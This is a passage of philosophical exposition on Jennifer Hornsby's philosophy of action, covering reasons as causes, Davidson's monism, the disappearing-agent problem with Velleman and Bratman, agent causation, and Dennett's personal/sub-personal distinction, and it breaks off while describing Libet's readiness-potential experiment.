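Hornsby is willing to accept Davidson's view of what such sentences imply, but she denies that this tells us what we are explaining, because "explains why" is extremely sensitive to what we want to know. She uses Bennett's bicycle example to argue that if stressing "Mary" instead of "bicycle" can change which answer will satisfy us, we can't assume that the question stays the same when we replace a sentence about Mary with a sentence about an event. Somebody who asked why there was an offering of aspirins might be content to hear that Y had a headache and that there was a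 packet in the drawer, but somebody who asked why X offered them would probably want to know what X was hoping to do.

Hornsby's answer deals with the objection, but there is a related one. What a question is about does not settle what makes the answer true. A causalist could agree that we are interested in X rather than in an event, but add that X's wanting to help explains what she did only because her wanting to help, or her starting to want to, caused her to move. If the causalist is right, a reason explanation tells us about the agent but is true because of event causation.

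White (2024), in *Action Explanation*, defends Hornsby's side of this disagreement, arguing that reason explanations are causal but that causally related events do not make them true. White thinks the most important point in this view's favor is that it saves two strong intuitions, that reason explanations are causal and that the mental states we cite in them are not items that stand in causal relations to actions. However, a causalist who has only the first intuition has no reason to be moved by this. To persuade such a causalist, one would have to show that something is wrong with the items he thinks do the causing.

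### Which items do the causing?

Hornsby takes (C) to be short for the claim that people's *havings* of reasons cause their actions. For Davidson, having a reason requires both a pro-attitude and a belief. So if Mary crosses the road, a typical instance of (C) would be that her wanting to be on the other side and her believing that she could get there by crossing caused her crossing of the road. Hornsby has several objections to such statements.

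One of them uses the earlier example of Mary at the light switch, who does three things in a single action, each with its own explanation. Which belief and desire caused the action? If we want a single cause, it must be something like Mary's desire for enough light to read by, together with her beliefs that the lamp would provide it, that the lamp would come on if she flipped the switch, that she could flip the switch by moving her finger, and so on. If we prefer shorter statements, we have to say that the action had many such causes.

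A causalist can accept that an action has many causes. A fire may start because of a dropped match, a dry summer and a strong wind, and we don't ask which was the real cause. Hornsby's example does, however, undermine the idea that for each action there is one belief and one desire that anyone explaining it must mention. That idea is easy to accept if we forget that we are always explaining some particular thing the person did.

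Hornsby (2015), in *Causality and "the mental"*, takes this further with the example of Ann, who flattens some dough. It is more helpful to explain this by saying that she is making bread, which involves flattening the dough at certain stages, than by saying that she wanted flattened dough. However many actions we count between her finding the first ingredient and taking the loaf out of the oven, it is not plausible that each was set off by its own belief and desire. Hornsby thinks that causalists picture people as boulders that lie around until something makes them move. But somebody making bread is already doing something, and usually has other projects under way.

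Another objection is about the word "and". If Mary's believing one thing *and* her wanting another caused her to cross the road, we could mean either of two things:

1. There is a single item made up of the belief and the desire, and this item caused her crossing.
2. The belief caused her crossing, and so did the desire.

Hornsby argues that one of these has to be right for there to be a relation between two items, but we don't obviously accept either when we say why Mary crossed. The difficulty does not arise for an ordinary "because". "Mary crossed because she wanted to be on the other side and thought that she could get there by crossing" has two clauses after "because", and we don't have to decide whether they name one thing, two things or nothing at all.

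But the second option doesn't seem absurd. A leak and a spark may each be a cause of an explosion even though neither would have produced it alone, and a causalist could say the same of Mary's belief and desire. So the "and" does not show that (C) is false, but it does show that someone who accepts (CE) has to make further choices before arriving at (C), and that our ordinary explanations don't settle those choices.

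Hornsby also points out that we sometimes explain what a person did by mentioning something she did *not* believe. Suppose there is a bus strike, and the woman is waiting at the stop because she doesn't believe that there is one. The possibility has never crossed her mind, so she has no belief that the buses are running normally either. If she had believed that there was a strike, she would have walked. This explanation of her waiting is causal, but it doesn't seem to name any cause. It is unclear whether her not believing something is a cause, or whether a law of nature could apply to it. A causalist will probably reply that the real causes are beliefs she does have, perhaps that a bus will come soon, and that the missing belief is only part of the background, but the explanation is true without any mention of those other beliefs.

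### Steward on "token states"

Many causalists would say that talk of a person's "believing" and "wanting" is loose, and that they really mean *token states*. The word "tree" contains two tokens of one type of letter, "e". Similarly, they hold that believing that the bus goes to Westminster is a type of state, and that every passenger who believes it has her own token of that type inside her.

Hornsby relies here on the philosopher Helen Steward, whose book *The Ontology of Mind* (1997) challenges this whole way of thinking. Hornsby calls the challenge "devastating". Steward concludes that no single category includes both what causalists call "events" and what they call "states".

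Hornsby gives two reasons to doubt the idea of token states, which philosophers modelled on "token events". First, the things we call "events" that are not particulars may not be types, as philosophers assumed, and so the particular ones may not be tokens of them. Second, even if we can divide events into types and tokens, we would need a further reason to think that states divide in a similar way.

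If two passengers on a bus are tired, they are in the same state, and saying so describes the passengers. It would be strange to add that there are also two tirednesses, one inside each passenger. The mistake is easy to make because we sometimes use the word "state" as if it named a thing. Hornsby thinks that causalists who treat wanting to help as a particular thing inside a person have confused two uses of the word.

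Vicente, a critic of Hornsby, misread her as holding that causal relations hold between events whereas causal explanations can relate states. Hornsby replies that she never thought this. If believing something is a state, it is a state that a whole person is in. We can use the fact that someone is in that state to explain other facts, but the state is not a thing that stands in a relation to what we are explaining.

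Davidson never spoke of token states, and his paper "Causal Relations" gives a reason to doubt the idea. On Steward's reading, which Hornsby accepts, he argued there that we cannot make sense of causal statements that mix events with standing conditions. A desire would have to count as a standing condition. So on Davidson's view, a statement like "her desire caused her movement" would be confused, even though defenders of the standard story he inspired say such things.

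Davidson's solution was to look for an event associated with the state. Bäckström (2013), in *Hur hamnade Sanaz på festen?* ("How did Sanaz end up at the party?"), explains this with an example. Sanaz goes to a party because she feels like dancing and thinks there may be dancing at the party. On Davidson's view, her attitudes are dispositions, not events, but her *coming to have* them is an event, and this event caused her to go. Bäckström also reports a reading by Fred Stoutland, on which Davidson thought only that some event associated with the agent's reason causes her action. Davidson could then avoid token states, and also the problem about "and", since one event might be enough.

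Bäckström thinks that Hornsby and Steward would object to Davidson on either reading. When we say that Sanaz went because she felt like dancing, we don't say when the feeling began. She may have felt like dancing all week. Some event in Sanaz may have caused her to set off when she did, but a causalist has to argue for that separately. It doesn't follow just from the fact that she went because she felt like dancing.

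### What happens to the argument for monism

If Hornsby is right about this, Davidson's argument from strict laws to the conclusion that mental events are physical is in trouble. Hornsby represents the argument as bringing together two kinds of statement:

1. An A caused a B.
2. Ms cause Ns.

In the first, "A" and "B" stand for the ordinary words we use to explain what people do. In the second, "M" and "N" stand for the vocabulary of exceptionless physical laws. The argument works if we have picked out an item as an A, because we can then infer that the same item is also an M. But "Mary crossed the road because she wanted to be on the other side" is not a statement of the first kind, because it doesn't pick out an item that could turn out to be an M. Reason explanations give us (CE), but Davidson needs (C) to get statements of the first kind.

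Hornsby thinks this is even clearer when reasons explain what people *think*. If we ask what made someone think that the cornflakes were in the cupboard, the answer may be that she believed two other things that made it a reasonable conclusion. To understand this answer, we have to see that the conclusion was reasonable, but we don't have to judge that states of believing those two things tend to produce a state of believing the third when they are in the same head. Hornsby is using Davidson's own idea that standards of rationality set psychology apart from physics.

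Davidson assumed only that *some* mental events cause physical ones, so his argument isn't affected by the fact that nothing happens when Mary leaves a question unanswered, or that we sometimes cite missing beliefs. And some mental items do look like events. If a sudden pain makes a man drop a plate, the pain seems to be a particular event that caused another. Hornsby says that mental language gives us no items that we could identify with the things that instantiate physical laws, which seems too strong unless she has some other account of sudden pains. But a monism based on cases like these would be much less than Davidson wanted. It would show that pains are physical events, but leave open how a person's wanting and believing things are related to the movements of her body.

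Hornsby proposes a different monism, about persons. She argues that when we explain what someone did, we come across people who have reasons, rather than reasons themselves, in the causal world. She holds that persons are "causally complex physical beings", with both mental and physical properties. The woman on the bus thinks that it goes to Westminster, and she also weighs a certain amount and takes up a seat. So the same thing makes both mental and physical statements true, which is what Davidson wanted to show about events. Her view is still anomalous, because it allows that no strict laws govern what people think and want. It also excludes Descartes's view that there are non-physical persons, or non-physical parts of persons, with causal powers.

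This may not be enough to count as monism. Davidson meant that mental events have descriptions in the vocabulary of physics, whereas Hornsby seems to mean that people are physical in the everyday sense, as boulders and barns are. She later explicitly distinguishes this sense from one tied to the science of physics. She thinks that many arguments for physicalism depend on the scientific sense, and that it is a mistake to confuse the two.

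Hornsby's monism of persons rules out souls, but not every view that philosophers call dualism. A philosopher who thinks that people are living bodies, and that their thoughts are non-physical properties of those bodies, could accept all of it. Hornsby does not try to rule out this kind of dualism by deriving facts about what people think from facts about physics. She thinks we can accept that people's minds make a difference to what happens without conceding anything to Descartes or to philosophers who want to reduce the mental to the physical.

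## Does the agent disappear if actions are caused by mental states?

Most of Hornsby's objections to the claim that reasons are causes concern the items that causalists identify as the causes. Another of her objections would stand even if those items existed. Suppose the woman at the bus stop has a particular belief and a particular desire inside her, and together they make her leg rise onto the step. We have mentioned a belief, a desire and a movement, but it is not obvious that we have mentioned anything *she* did. Philosophers call this the problem of the *disappearing agent*.

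The problem is awkward for causalists because their theory is meant to explain the difference between what people do and what happens to them. In *The explanatory role of being rational* (2009), Michael Smith sets out the view that a bodily movement merely happens to an agent unless her desires and beliefs suitably cause it. The worry is that even a movement they do suitably cause might merely happen to her.

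### The view from outside

Thomas Nagel gave a well-known statement of the worry in *The View from Nowhere* (1986). He asks us to picture the world from outside, as a flow of events and states, each caused by others or uncaused. If the woman looks for her boarding of the bus in this picture, she finds nerve impulses, muscle contractions and a rising leg. Her action seems to be part of a "larger course of events that no one 'does' but that happens". The worry would be just as serious if some of these events had no cause, so it is not a worry that earlier causes force her to board.

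In *Agency and Alienation* (2004), Hornsby agrees with Nagel that nobody in this picture does anything, but she thinks his alarm comes from a mistake about the word "do". The woman gets on the bus, and her getting on is an event, but she does not *do* that event, as if it could have existed without her and she had to perform it. You can't identify her getting on the bus without identifying her. So a picture that left people out would leave out their actions too, and we should not expect to find ourselves in it.

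David Hume had drawn a stranger conclusion from anatomy in 1748. Anatomists had found that when we move a limb at will, muscles, nerves and "animal spirits" (a fine fluid then believed to run through the nerves) move before the limb does. Hume argued that we therefore have no power to move our limbs, only a power to move the animal spirits, which eventually move our limbs in a way we do not understand. If he is right, the only thing we can do is something we never intend to do and most people have never heard of.

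Hornsby thinks Hume's view of causation led him to say that people can't move their arms, though she doesn't suggest he really believed it. He was trying to show that we have no experience of causal power. If causation always goes from one event to an adjacent one, an act of will in the brain can directly affect only what is next to it in the brain, and nothing there is a person who can raise an arm.

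But this picture of causation does not require Hume's conclusion. A person who flips a switch turns on the lamp, even though a current must first run along a wire. Similarly, if an act of will moves the spirits and the spirits move the arm, the act of will has moved the arm. Hornsby could reply that we still know only what the act of will did, not what the person did. That seems right, but it is the same worry Nagel raised.

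Hornsby updates Hume with a story about Jane, who receives a very detailed account of the electrochemical impulses and neural transmission that occur when someone moves his arm at will. The account never mentions the organism in which all this takes place, yet Jane is told that she now knows everything that happens in such a case. She understands much better than Hume did how an arm comes to move. But she cannot find an event among these internal events that is a human being's *doing* something.

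A causalist will say that Jane's failure proves little, because her teachers didn't tell her about the rest of the organism. If she learned about the rest of the body and its surroundings, she might realise that she was looking at a man waving to a friend, just as someone with a list of the dots in a newspaper photograph might work out that they form a face. Hornsby allows that Jane could find people moving their bodies if she looked at what was in front of her differently. But then she would be using the idea of a person, which was not part of the neuroscience. The two sides seem to agree about what Jane would need to recognise the action, but they disagree about whether it was there in the neural events before she recognised it.

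Hornsby argued in 1993 that an action can't be picked out by someone who knows only about a series of physical events. Steward (2001), in *Do Actions Occur Inside the Body?*, finds the argument very powerful. When Peter switches on a kettle, his neurons fire, his muscles contract, his finger moves, the switch goes down and the element begins to heat up. We don't know where in this series his action begins or ends, and it's hard to see how a further experiment could tell us. So it seems that someone who knew only about the series could not pick out Peter's action, even under some other name.

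The argument counts against anyone who hopes to discover that Peter's action is identical with one exact stretch of neural events, but it counts less against someone who thinks the action is made up of such events. No one can say exactly where a mountain begins, but mountains are made of rock. Peter's action might have similarly vague boundaries.

### Velleman's motive

Some philosophers who accept the standard story have shared Nagel's worry and tried to answer it by adding another mental state to the story. They were also responding to Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished desires that a person identifies with from desires that move her even though she doesn't identify with them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this distinction led to much writing about "full-blooded" agency.

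David Velleman's "What Happens When Someone Acts?" (1992) is one of the main examples. He describes his problem as "finding an agent at work amid the workings of the mind". His cases include the addict who injects heroin although she knows it would be better to resist, and the person who says afterwards, "It was my resentment speaking, not I." Velleman thinks the standard story is true of these people. Their desires and beliefs cause their behaviour, but they do not take part in it as fully as an agent can. We have to add something to the story to account for the full kind of agency, which he calls agency *par excellence*.

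Velleman looks for a mental state that does what we think of the agent as doing. When someone deliberates, she steps back from her motives, considers how good they are as reasons, and backs the better ones. He proposes that the desire to act in accordance with reasons plays this role. This desire adds its force to whichever motive seems to provide the stronger reason, so the person may act on that motive even if another was originally more powerful.

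He argues that the state that plays the agent's role must be one she cannot disown by stepping back and asking whether to let it move her, as she can with almost any motive. If she could disown it, she would be the one assessing it, and we would have to find another state that plays her role. The desire to act in accordance with reasons meets this condition because it drives the assessing. Even when she asks whether she has good reason to be moved by that desire, it is already motivating her to ask.

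Hornsby thinks Velleman has misunderstood the problem he took from Nagel. In Nagel's picture nobody does anything, including addicts and resentful friends. If the picture is a threat to agency, Velleman cannot accept the standard story for half-hearted actions and add a state only for wholehearted ones. If it is not a threat, he does not need a state that plays the agent's role. She also says his extra state is "too little too late". It is too little because whole human beings act, not inhabitants of their minds, and too late because a human being was already involved in everything that led to the action.

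She also rejects the idea that the addict is merely a place where desires cause movements. The addict may wish she did not have the desire she acts on, but it is hers, and she uses her own capacities to find the needle and inject herself. We understand her as lacking self-control only because she is the sort of being who could have had it. *Anarchic hand syndrome*, a rare condition in which brain damage makes a person's hand move against her will, would be a better example of something taking over.

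Velleman could reply that he was asking both what makes something a person's action at all and what makes her its author in a fuller sense. The motive he proposes answers only the second question. He did say that an agent participates in every action, in the sense that she does it, and he may have thought that the standard story explains this well enough. This reply makes his view more coherent, but it also means that the motive doesn't help with Nagel's worry.

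There is also probably no single line between full and defective agency. Hornsby describes a woman who puts on her coat, leaves the office, buys an evening newspaper and gets on the bus home. She doesn't deliberate much or express any deep values, but nothing is wrong with her agency. The qualities we admire in agents, such as self-control, self-knowledge, responsiveness to reasons and wholeheartedness, come in degrees, and people rarely show all of them at once. Millgram (2019) similarly complains in *Bounded Agency* that recent work on agency in general describes an ideal agent and then treats the rest of us as falling short.

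### Bratman's policies

Michael Bratman adds a different state. He accepts that human agency had better be part of an order in which events cause events, but agrees that we sometimes think of an agent as governing what she does, and not just as a place where things push and pull. Young children have beliefs and desires that move them. Bratman thinks that adults can also have *policies* about which of their desires to treat as reasons. The policy he has in mind has two parts:

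- to treat some desired end as providing reasons in the deliberation that leads one to act; and
- to treat it in this way as a result of having this very policy.

Suppose the woman at the bus stop often wants to avoid people she owes money to, but has a policy of giving this want no weight. When she stays at the stop and faces her creditor, Bratman can say that she has governed her own action, because such policies represent where she stands. They do so because they help make her the same agent over time. Bratman thinks that being the same agent over time consists mainly in psychological ties between earlier and later attitudes, and lasting policies provide many of these ties.

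Hornsby doubts that ordinary people have policies of this sort. When we call a man considerate, we don't mean that his actions result from a policy of treating other people's feelings as reasons, and of doing so because of the policy. If he had a policy, it would probably be "Be considerate". She also thinks that Bratman looks for self-determination in the wrong place. A self-determined person does many ordinary things in a day, and it would be strange to say that she is self-determined only when a policy causes something. Hornsby thinks the effort of relying on such policies all the time would make it harder for a person to notice what was going on around her.

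Bratman's defenders can say that a person can have a policy without reciting it. In *Rational Planning Agency* (2017), Bratman describes how plans we have already made settle some questions about the future, raise others about means, and filter out certain options. A policy could work in the same way without the agent noticing. The considerate man does not weigh up whether to mock a nervous speaker, because the option never occurs to him. His policy would then always be part of how he thinks, and wouldn't need to be activated.

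This seems to answer the objection about effort well. It answers the objection about evidence less well, because if the only sign of the policy is that the man acts considerately, it is hard to see why we should say he has a policy with that complicated content and not just a kind character. Still, Hornsby's objections here are to the particular state that Bratman chose, and a causalist might choose a more plausible one.

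### Can an agent consist in her states at work?

Velleman and Bratman both assume that if the right states operate in the right way, nothing further is needed for the agent to have played her part. One can hold this without singling out a particular state to play the agent's role. When a woman digests her lunch, her stomach churns and enzymes break down the food. Her digesting consists in her organs doing these things, and nobody concludes that she isn't digesting because she isn't one of the enzymes. Perhaps her getting on the bus likewise consists in her beliefs, desires and intentions guiding her movements. If so, she has not disappeared, because those states are hers.

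Hornsby argues that no combination of states and events from an account that leaves out human beings could amount to someone's intentionally doing something. She considers the suggestion that when causalists say "beliefs and desires cause actions", this is only shorthand for the claim that a person's believing something and her desiring something cause her to do something. The longer version mentions the person repeatedly, but Hornsby replies that it is still offered as the whole causal story, and so hides the fact that the person exercised a capacity to bring something about.

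She also thinks that causalists leave out the agent when they identify actions with bodily movements. When a driver slams on her brakes, her moving her foot is an action, but the foot's movement is not, because it isn't somebody doing something.

A causalist can avoid that last criticism by saying that the driver's beliefs and desires cause her *moving* of her foot. But her moving her foot is already an action, and he wanted to explain what makes a movement an action. If he goes back to saying that they cause the foot's movement, he has to say which ways of causing it amount to her moving it, and he faces the problem of deviant causal chains again. The comparison with digestion fails here. A physiologist can say which processes in the stomach make up digestion without already knowing which of them are cases of somebody's digesting something. So far, nobody has done the same for action.

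That failure suggests that if we talked only about the agent's states and never about the agent, we could not tell which of the events in her were things she did. It does not prove that acting is anything more than the operation of those states, since some chairs consist of nothing but wood even though nobody can define "chair" in terms of wood.

### What agents cause

Bratman says it is difficult to know what it could mean for the agent, as distinct from psychological events and states, to play a basic role in producing her action. Hornsby thinks this is difficult only if we suppose that the agent produces her action. A driver who slams on her brakes causes the car to stop suddenly. A tea drinker who puts her cup on the table causes the cup to be on the table. In each case the person causes the *result* of her action, not the action itself, which is her causing of that result.

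We can also say that the driver's slamming on the brakes caused the car to stop. Hornsby accepts both statements. She doesn't think we have to choose between the driver and her action as the cause, because the action is not something separate that the driver had to set off. When we ask why the driver slammed on the brakes, we already know what part she played in stopping the car, and we want to know why she did it.

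Hornsby contrasts this with *agent causation*. Its defenders hold that a person can cause something in a way that we cannot explain as one event causing another. Some, such as Richard Taylor, say that people cause their own actions. Taylor argued that when he acts he makes something happen, that he is not identical with any event or state, and therefore that no event or state can be the real cause of what he makes happen. Hornsby thinks he confuses his action with its result. If he puts a cup on a table, the result is that the cup is on the table, and an event, his putting it there, caused that result. It doesn't follow that another event made him put it there, so he doesn't need to add himself as an extra cause at the start of the chain.

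A causalist may object that for the driver to cause the car to stop is just for some event that is her action to cause it to stop, so agents cause things only in the sense that their actions do. Hornsby answers that this explanation uses the notion of *her* action, and we do not know which events are the driver's actions unless we know what the driver caused. This shows that we understand the notions of an agent's action and an agent's causing something together, but it does not settle whether one of them could be more basic in reality.

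Steward is more willing to use the term "agent causation". In *Causing Things and Doing Things*, Steward (2014) defends the idea against the objection that causes must fall under general laws, and that it makes little sense to say that agents like a particular woman always produce events like the one she produced. Steward replies that we ask two different kinds of question about causes. A scientist who asks what causes cancer wants to know which factors matter, and for that she needs regularities. Someone who hears a knock at the door at night wants to know who or what is knocking, and a law about the sounds that wood makes would not tell him. General facts still limit the possible answers, since a spider, for example, lacks the power to knock like that.

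This makes causation by things seem less mysterious, but also less distinctive of people, since Steward applies the same idea to printers and washing machines. Many philosophers would accept that a washing machine's spinning the clothes consists in what its parts do, and they will ask why a woman's raising her arm is any different.

### The capacity to raise an arm

Hornsby's own account of raising an arm starts from something that causalists can accept. When someone intentionally raises her arm, she tries to raise it, and it goes up because she tries. This isn't enough, because it is also true when, much as in Peacocke's case, a neuroscientist responds to her trying by making her arm go up himself. In *Agency and Alienation*, Hornsby proposes that someone raises her arm intentionally if and only if

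1. she tries to raise it;
2. in trying, she exercises her capacity to raise it; and
3. as a result, her arm rises because she tries to raise it.

The neuroscientist prevents her from exercising her capacity by acting before she does. Someone who holds her arm down thwarts the capacity, and paralysis destroys it. A person with anarchic hand syndrome does not exercise this capacity when her hand moves against her will.

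Hornsby acknowledges that this account is circular. It appeals to a capacity to raise one's arm at will, which nobody could understand without understanding what it is to raise one's arm intentionally. She accepts the circularity because she wants to show how trying, moving and having a capacity are connected, not to build the idea of action out of simpler materials. Hyman defends a similar ambition in *Three Fallacies about Action*. He defines an action as the causing of some kind of change. He calls this definition "connective", a term he borrows from P. F. Strawson, because it relates action to ideas such as power, cause and event without implying that any of them is simpler.

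Alfred Mele has tried to give informative, non-circular conditions for action, partly to answer philosophers who deny that explanations of action are causal. Hornsby thinks that people who regard this task as compulsory have overlooked a more modest causalism. One can hold that a woman's arm rises *because* she tries to raise it, even if one cannot say, without presupposing agency, what kind of "because" that is.

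If a critic who refuses the circularity could give a non-circular account, he could explain how creatures that act came from a world where nothing did, and he could decide hard cases. Hornsby's account does not help much with hard cases. In Peacocke's case, people who accept all three of her conditions can still disagree. Those who regard the neurophysiologist as interfering will say that the patient's capacity is not exercised, while those who regard him as a prosthesis will say that she has her capacity back.

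The critic also has to say what the right kind of causal chain is. Until he does, he has no account of how the climber who loses his grip differs from one who lets go. Hornsby can at least say that only the climber who lets go exercises his capacity to open his hands at will, and this connects the case with facts we can check, such as whether he could have kept hold if he had chosen to. It is reasonable to look for a fuller account, but causalists can't object to Hornsby's merely because it is circular unless they can produce one that isn't.

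### Where actions are

Philosophers who sympathise with Hornsby have worried about how she relates an action to the movement of the agent's body. In *Actions* (1980), she pointed out that "move" has two uses. A man can move his arm, and his arm can move. If he moves his arm, he causes it to move, so she concluded that his moving it is an event that causes its movement. But the events that cause an arm to move are inside the body, so actions seemed to be inside the body too.

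It is hard to believe that actions happen inside the agent, since we see people wave and kick footballs. Steward blames the step from "his moving his arm is his *causing* of its movement" to "his moving his arm is a *cause* of its movement". When a washing machine spins some clothes, switches click and circuits close inside it, and these are among the causes of the spinning. But the whole machine spins the clothes, and we can watch it do so. We can't locate its spinning of the clothes more precisely than where the machine is. Steward says that people's actions likewise happen where the people are, not somewhere inside them.

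Hornsby also argued from the fact that someone who learns that clenching her fist contracts certain muscles in her arm can contract them by clenching her fist. The muscles contract before the fist has closed, so it seems that her clenching must occur even earlier, inside her. Steward answers that an action can continue after the effect it causes. A golfer's swing continues after the club has hit the ball, and how she follows through is part of how she hits it. Likewise, the woman's contracting her muscles is the same action as her clenching her fist, and it isn't over until her fist is clenched.

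Steward notes that Hornsby long ago gave up the view that actions are inside the body. Hornsby needed to give it up because it fits badly with her objection to Hume. If a person's action is hidden inside her and the movement of her arm is only its effect, then she is related to her arm much as a captain is to a ship. Some of this distance between a person and her body may remain in the capacity account, on which her arm rises because she tries to raise it.

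One way to remove the distance is to say that her raising her arm and her arm's rising are the same event. Hornsby resisted this in 2004 because the standard story also identifies actions with bodily movements. But one can accept the identification without the standard story by borrowing an idea from *disjunctivists* about perception. They hold that when it looks to someone as if there is a cup in front of her, either she is seeing a cup or it merely looks to her as if there is one, and that seeing a cup is not the mere appearance of one with a suitable cause added. Similarly, when a woman's arm goes up, either she is raising it or it is merely going up. Her raising it would be one kind of going up, and not a mere going up caused by a desire and belief. We then don't have to ask what turns a mere movement into an action, and we can see the action itself when we see her arm go up.

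Steward reports that by 2012 Hornsby herself was calling the identification "very natural", partly because nobody can see any difference between the woman's raising her arm and the arm's going up. Steward is not persuaded, because a statue and its clay also look the same and are in the same place, yet many philosophers think they are two things. Moreover, a person's raising of her arm may be eager, but the arm's rising cannot be. Hyman objects that causing a change cannot be the same as the change, just as the murder of Caesar cannot be the same as his death. He concludes that the action is neither the arm's movement nor an event that causes it.

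The identification also conflicts with Hornsby's claim that agents cause the results of their actions and not the actions themselves. The arm's rising looks like a result that the woman causes when she raises it. If it is also her action, then she causes her action, as Taylor said. A disjunctivist could reply that in the ordinary case she simply raises her arm and doesn't cause it to rise, but this gives up the link between moving something and causing it to move. Steward's view avoids the difficulty because it makes the woman's action visible without identifying it with her arm's rising. It still has to explain how an action that happens where the woman is depends on the smaller events inside her, and Steward admits that this is hard to do.

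## Can events in the brain explain why a person acted?

If it is hard to say how a person's action depends on the smaller events inside her, we might start with those events. Suppose neuroscientists knew exactly how each event in the woman's brain led to the next as she got on her bus. In *Content and Consciousness* (1969), the American philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason to doubt that they would then know why she got on. Hornsby defends what he said there, although she thinks he later abandoned it.

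### Two levels of explanation

When a man touches a hot pan and snatches his hand away, we can say that he was in pain, that he knew where it hurt, and that this made him react. Dennett called this the *personal* level of explanation, and he thought that nothing more could be said in its vocabulary. If we go on to describe the man's nerves and brain, we are explaining things at the *sub-personal* level, and Dennett held that we are no longer talking about the man's pain. He found this idea implicit in Ryle and Wittgenstein, who both thought that philosophers wrongly look to internal machinery to answer questions about people.

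Dennett used the distinction to reject many philosophers' assumption that pains and beliefs must be non-physical if they are not brain states. He argued that we mention pains and beliefs in one kind of explanation and brain states in another, so it makes no sense to say that they are the same things. We can refuse to say so without supposing that anything non-physical exists.

Brains are parts of people, but Hornsby argues that the two levels are not just the level of a whole and the level of its parts. She contrasts people with a gas. If we heat a gas in a sealed container, its pressure rises, and the gas laws explain this by relating pressure to temperature and volume. Kinetic theory explains the same rise by the molecules moving faster and so hitting the walls harder and more often. Hornsby denies that scientists will ever find a second explanation of this kind for what people do, and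 her objection does not depend on how complicated brains are. Both explanations of the gas are impersonal, and neither is meant to show that a rise in pressure was a sensible thing for the gas to bring about. When we say that the woman got on because she thought the bus went to Westminster, we do show that getting on made sense to her. According to Hornsby, no impersonal description of what happened inside the woman could show that.

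A critic may point out that a single molecule doesn't have a temperature either. Someone who described only the speeds of molecules would never mention temperature, but physicists can still explain it by relating it to the average energy of the molecules' motion. Similarly, neurons could still explain beliefs even though we stop mentioning beliefs when we describe neurons. Hornsby must also claim that nobody could connect beliefs with neurons in the way that physicists connect temperature with molecules. The case for this claim depends on what she and Davidson say about rationality. Davidson's argument from rationality against strict psychological laws would support it, but he did not regard that argument as a proof.

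She draws two commitments from Dennett's distinction:

1. We must take the personal level seriously, as a level of genuine explanation.
2. We must not treat sub-personal facts as answers to questions that call for personal-level explanations.

Hornsby thinks Descartes tried to keep the first commitment, because he wanted to leave room for reasons to explain what people do, but broke the second. Many recent philosophers break both. They write "an experience causes a belief" when they mean that someone believes something because of how things look to her, or "two beliefs produce a third" when they mean that someone reaches a conclusion. Once they leave the person out of the sentence, it is natural to look for the causes in the brain.

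### What moves the hand?

Descartes held that the soul moves a gland in the middle of the brain, and that the gland drives animal spirits through the nerves to the muscles. Ryle complained that nobody could understand how something non-physical moves a muscle. Hornsby thinks there is a further problem, which would remain if the soul were physical. When someone moves her hand at will, what is her soul trying to do? It can't be trying to move the gland, because people who move their hands needn't have any thoughts about glands. It must be trying to move the hand, and it could do this in either of two ways:

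- It could move the hand directly. But the soul acts on the gland, and the hand is some distance away, so this would be like moving a cup across the room just by willing it to move.
- It could move the hand indirectly, by moving the gland. But to do one thing by doing another, a rational being has to know how the second thing affects the first. Someone who turns on a light by flipping a switch knows that the switch works the light. The soul has no such knowledge about glands and hands.

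Hornsby then replaces the soul with a small part of the brain. Physicalists often say that when someone tries to move her hand, her trying is a physical event in her brain. If so, does the part of her brain where this event happens move the hand directly or indirectly? It is too far away to move the hand directly, and little bits of brain don't know how to move hands by moving something else.

Physicalists will reply that they never supposed a part of the brain could try to do anything. This seems right, so the dilemma does not apply to them. Only an agent who does one thing by doing another needs to know how the two are connected. A burning fuse sets off a firework indirectly without knowing anything about gunpowder. A physicalist who says only that an event in the brain causes a hand to move by way of nerves and muscles has not described an agent, and so does not have to say what an agent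 knows.

Hornsby anticipates this reply. She says her comparison with Descartes still shows that the physicalist's account leaves out anyone with the power to move a hand when she wants to. But she already made this complaint with the story of Jane and the neural events, and the dilemma adds no support for it against a physicalist who ascribes no agency to parts of the brain. The dilemma works better against people who say that the brain wants, chooses or decides things.

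We avoid the dilemma if we say that the woman moves her hand and that no part of her does. Hornsby accepts that philosophers can still ask how she is able to move it when she wants to, but thinks the right answer is "She just can". We turn on a light by doing something else, so we can explain how we do it. But ordinarily a person doesn't move her hand by doing something else.

### What neuroscience does explain

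Hornsby intends this answer only for philosophers who find it mysterious that what we think can affect what we do. She thinks scientists ask a similar-sounding question that is perfectly good, namely what it is about our brains and nervous systems that enables us to move our arms at will, recognise faces, understand speech, do sums and get angry. We don't know the answers, and we need experiments to find them.

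She also thinks that her distinction gives scientists more freedom. If facts about the brain do not have to repeat the explanations we give by mentioning beliefs, scientists can look for whatever structure the brain has. If they did have to, scientists might need to find something in the brain with the structure of a person's reasoning, such as symbols combined according to rules. Some philosophers have accepted this requirement but expected the brain to turn out to be a network of simple connected units without such symbols, and a few concluded that people do not have beliefs. Without the requirement, there is no reason to draw this conclusion.

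Hornsby refers here to John McDowell's distinction between what *enables* a fact at the personal level and what *constitutes* it. The woman could not have stepped onto the bus if her spinal cord had been cut, so an undamaged spinal cord enabled her to do it. But her stepping on to avoid her creditor does not consist in her having an undamaged spinal cord. Hornsby would likewise say that the woman could not have got on without the events in her motor cortex, but that her getting on for a reason does not consist in them.

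The spinal cord example is easy to accept because nobody would think that having an undamaged spinal cord is an action. The motor cortex is a harder case. If a stroke damages it and the woman can no longer raise her arm, we learn that her ability depended on it. But we would expect this whether the events there constitute her raising her arm or only enable her to do it. The churning of the stomach, for example, seems both to constitute digestion and to enable it. Evidence from brain damage therefore does not show which description is right, and philosophers who think that neural events only enable people to act need another argument.

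### Libet's clock

One set of experiments seems to challenge personal-level explanation more directly. In 1965, researchers reported that the voltage at the scalp changes slowly before people make a movement at a time they choose. This change, known as the *readiness potential*, can begin a second or more before the movement. In *Time of Conscious Intention to Act*, Libet, Gleason and colleagues (1983) asked whether people become aware of wanting to move as early as the readiness potential begins.

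Six right-handed college students took part, but one student's recordings were too poor to be much use, so the results come from five. Each student sat in a lounge chair and watched a screen about two metres away. A spot of light moved around the edge of the screen like the hand of a clock, once every 2.56 seconds. After the spot had completed one circle, the student could flex the fingers or wrist of her right hand whenever she felt like it. In most sessions the experimenters also told her to let the urge appear on its own, without planning when to act. A few seconds after moving, she reported where the spot had been when she first became aware of wanting to move. Electrodes on her forearm recorded when her muscles became active, and electrodes on her scalp recorded the readiness potential.

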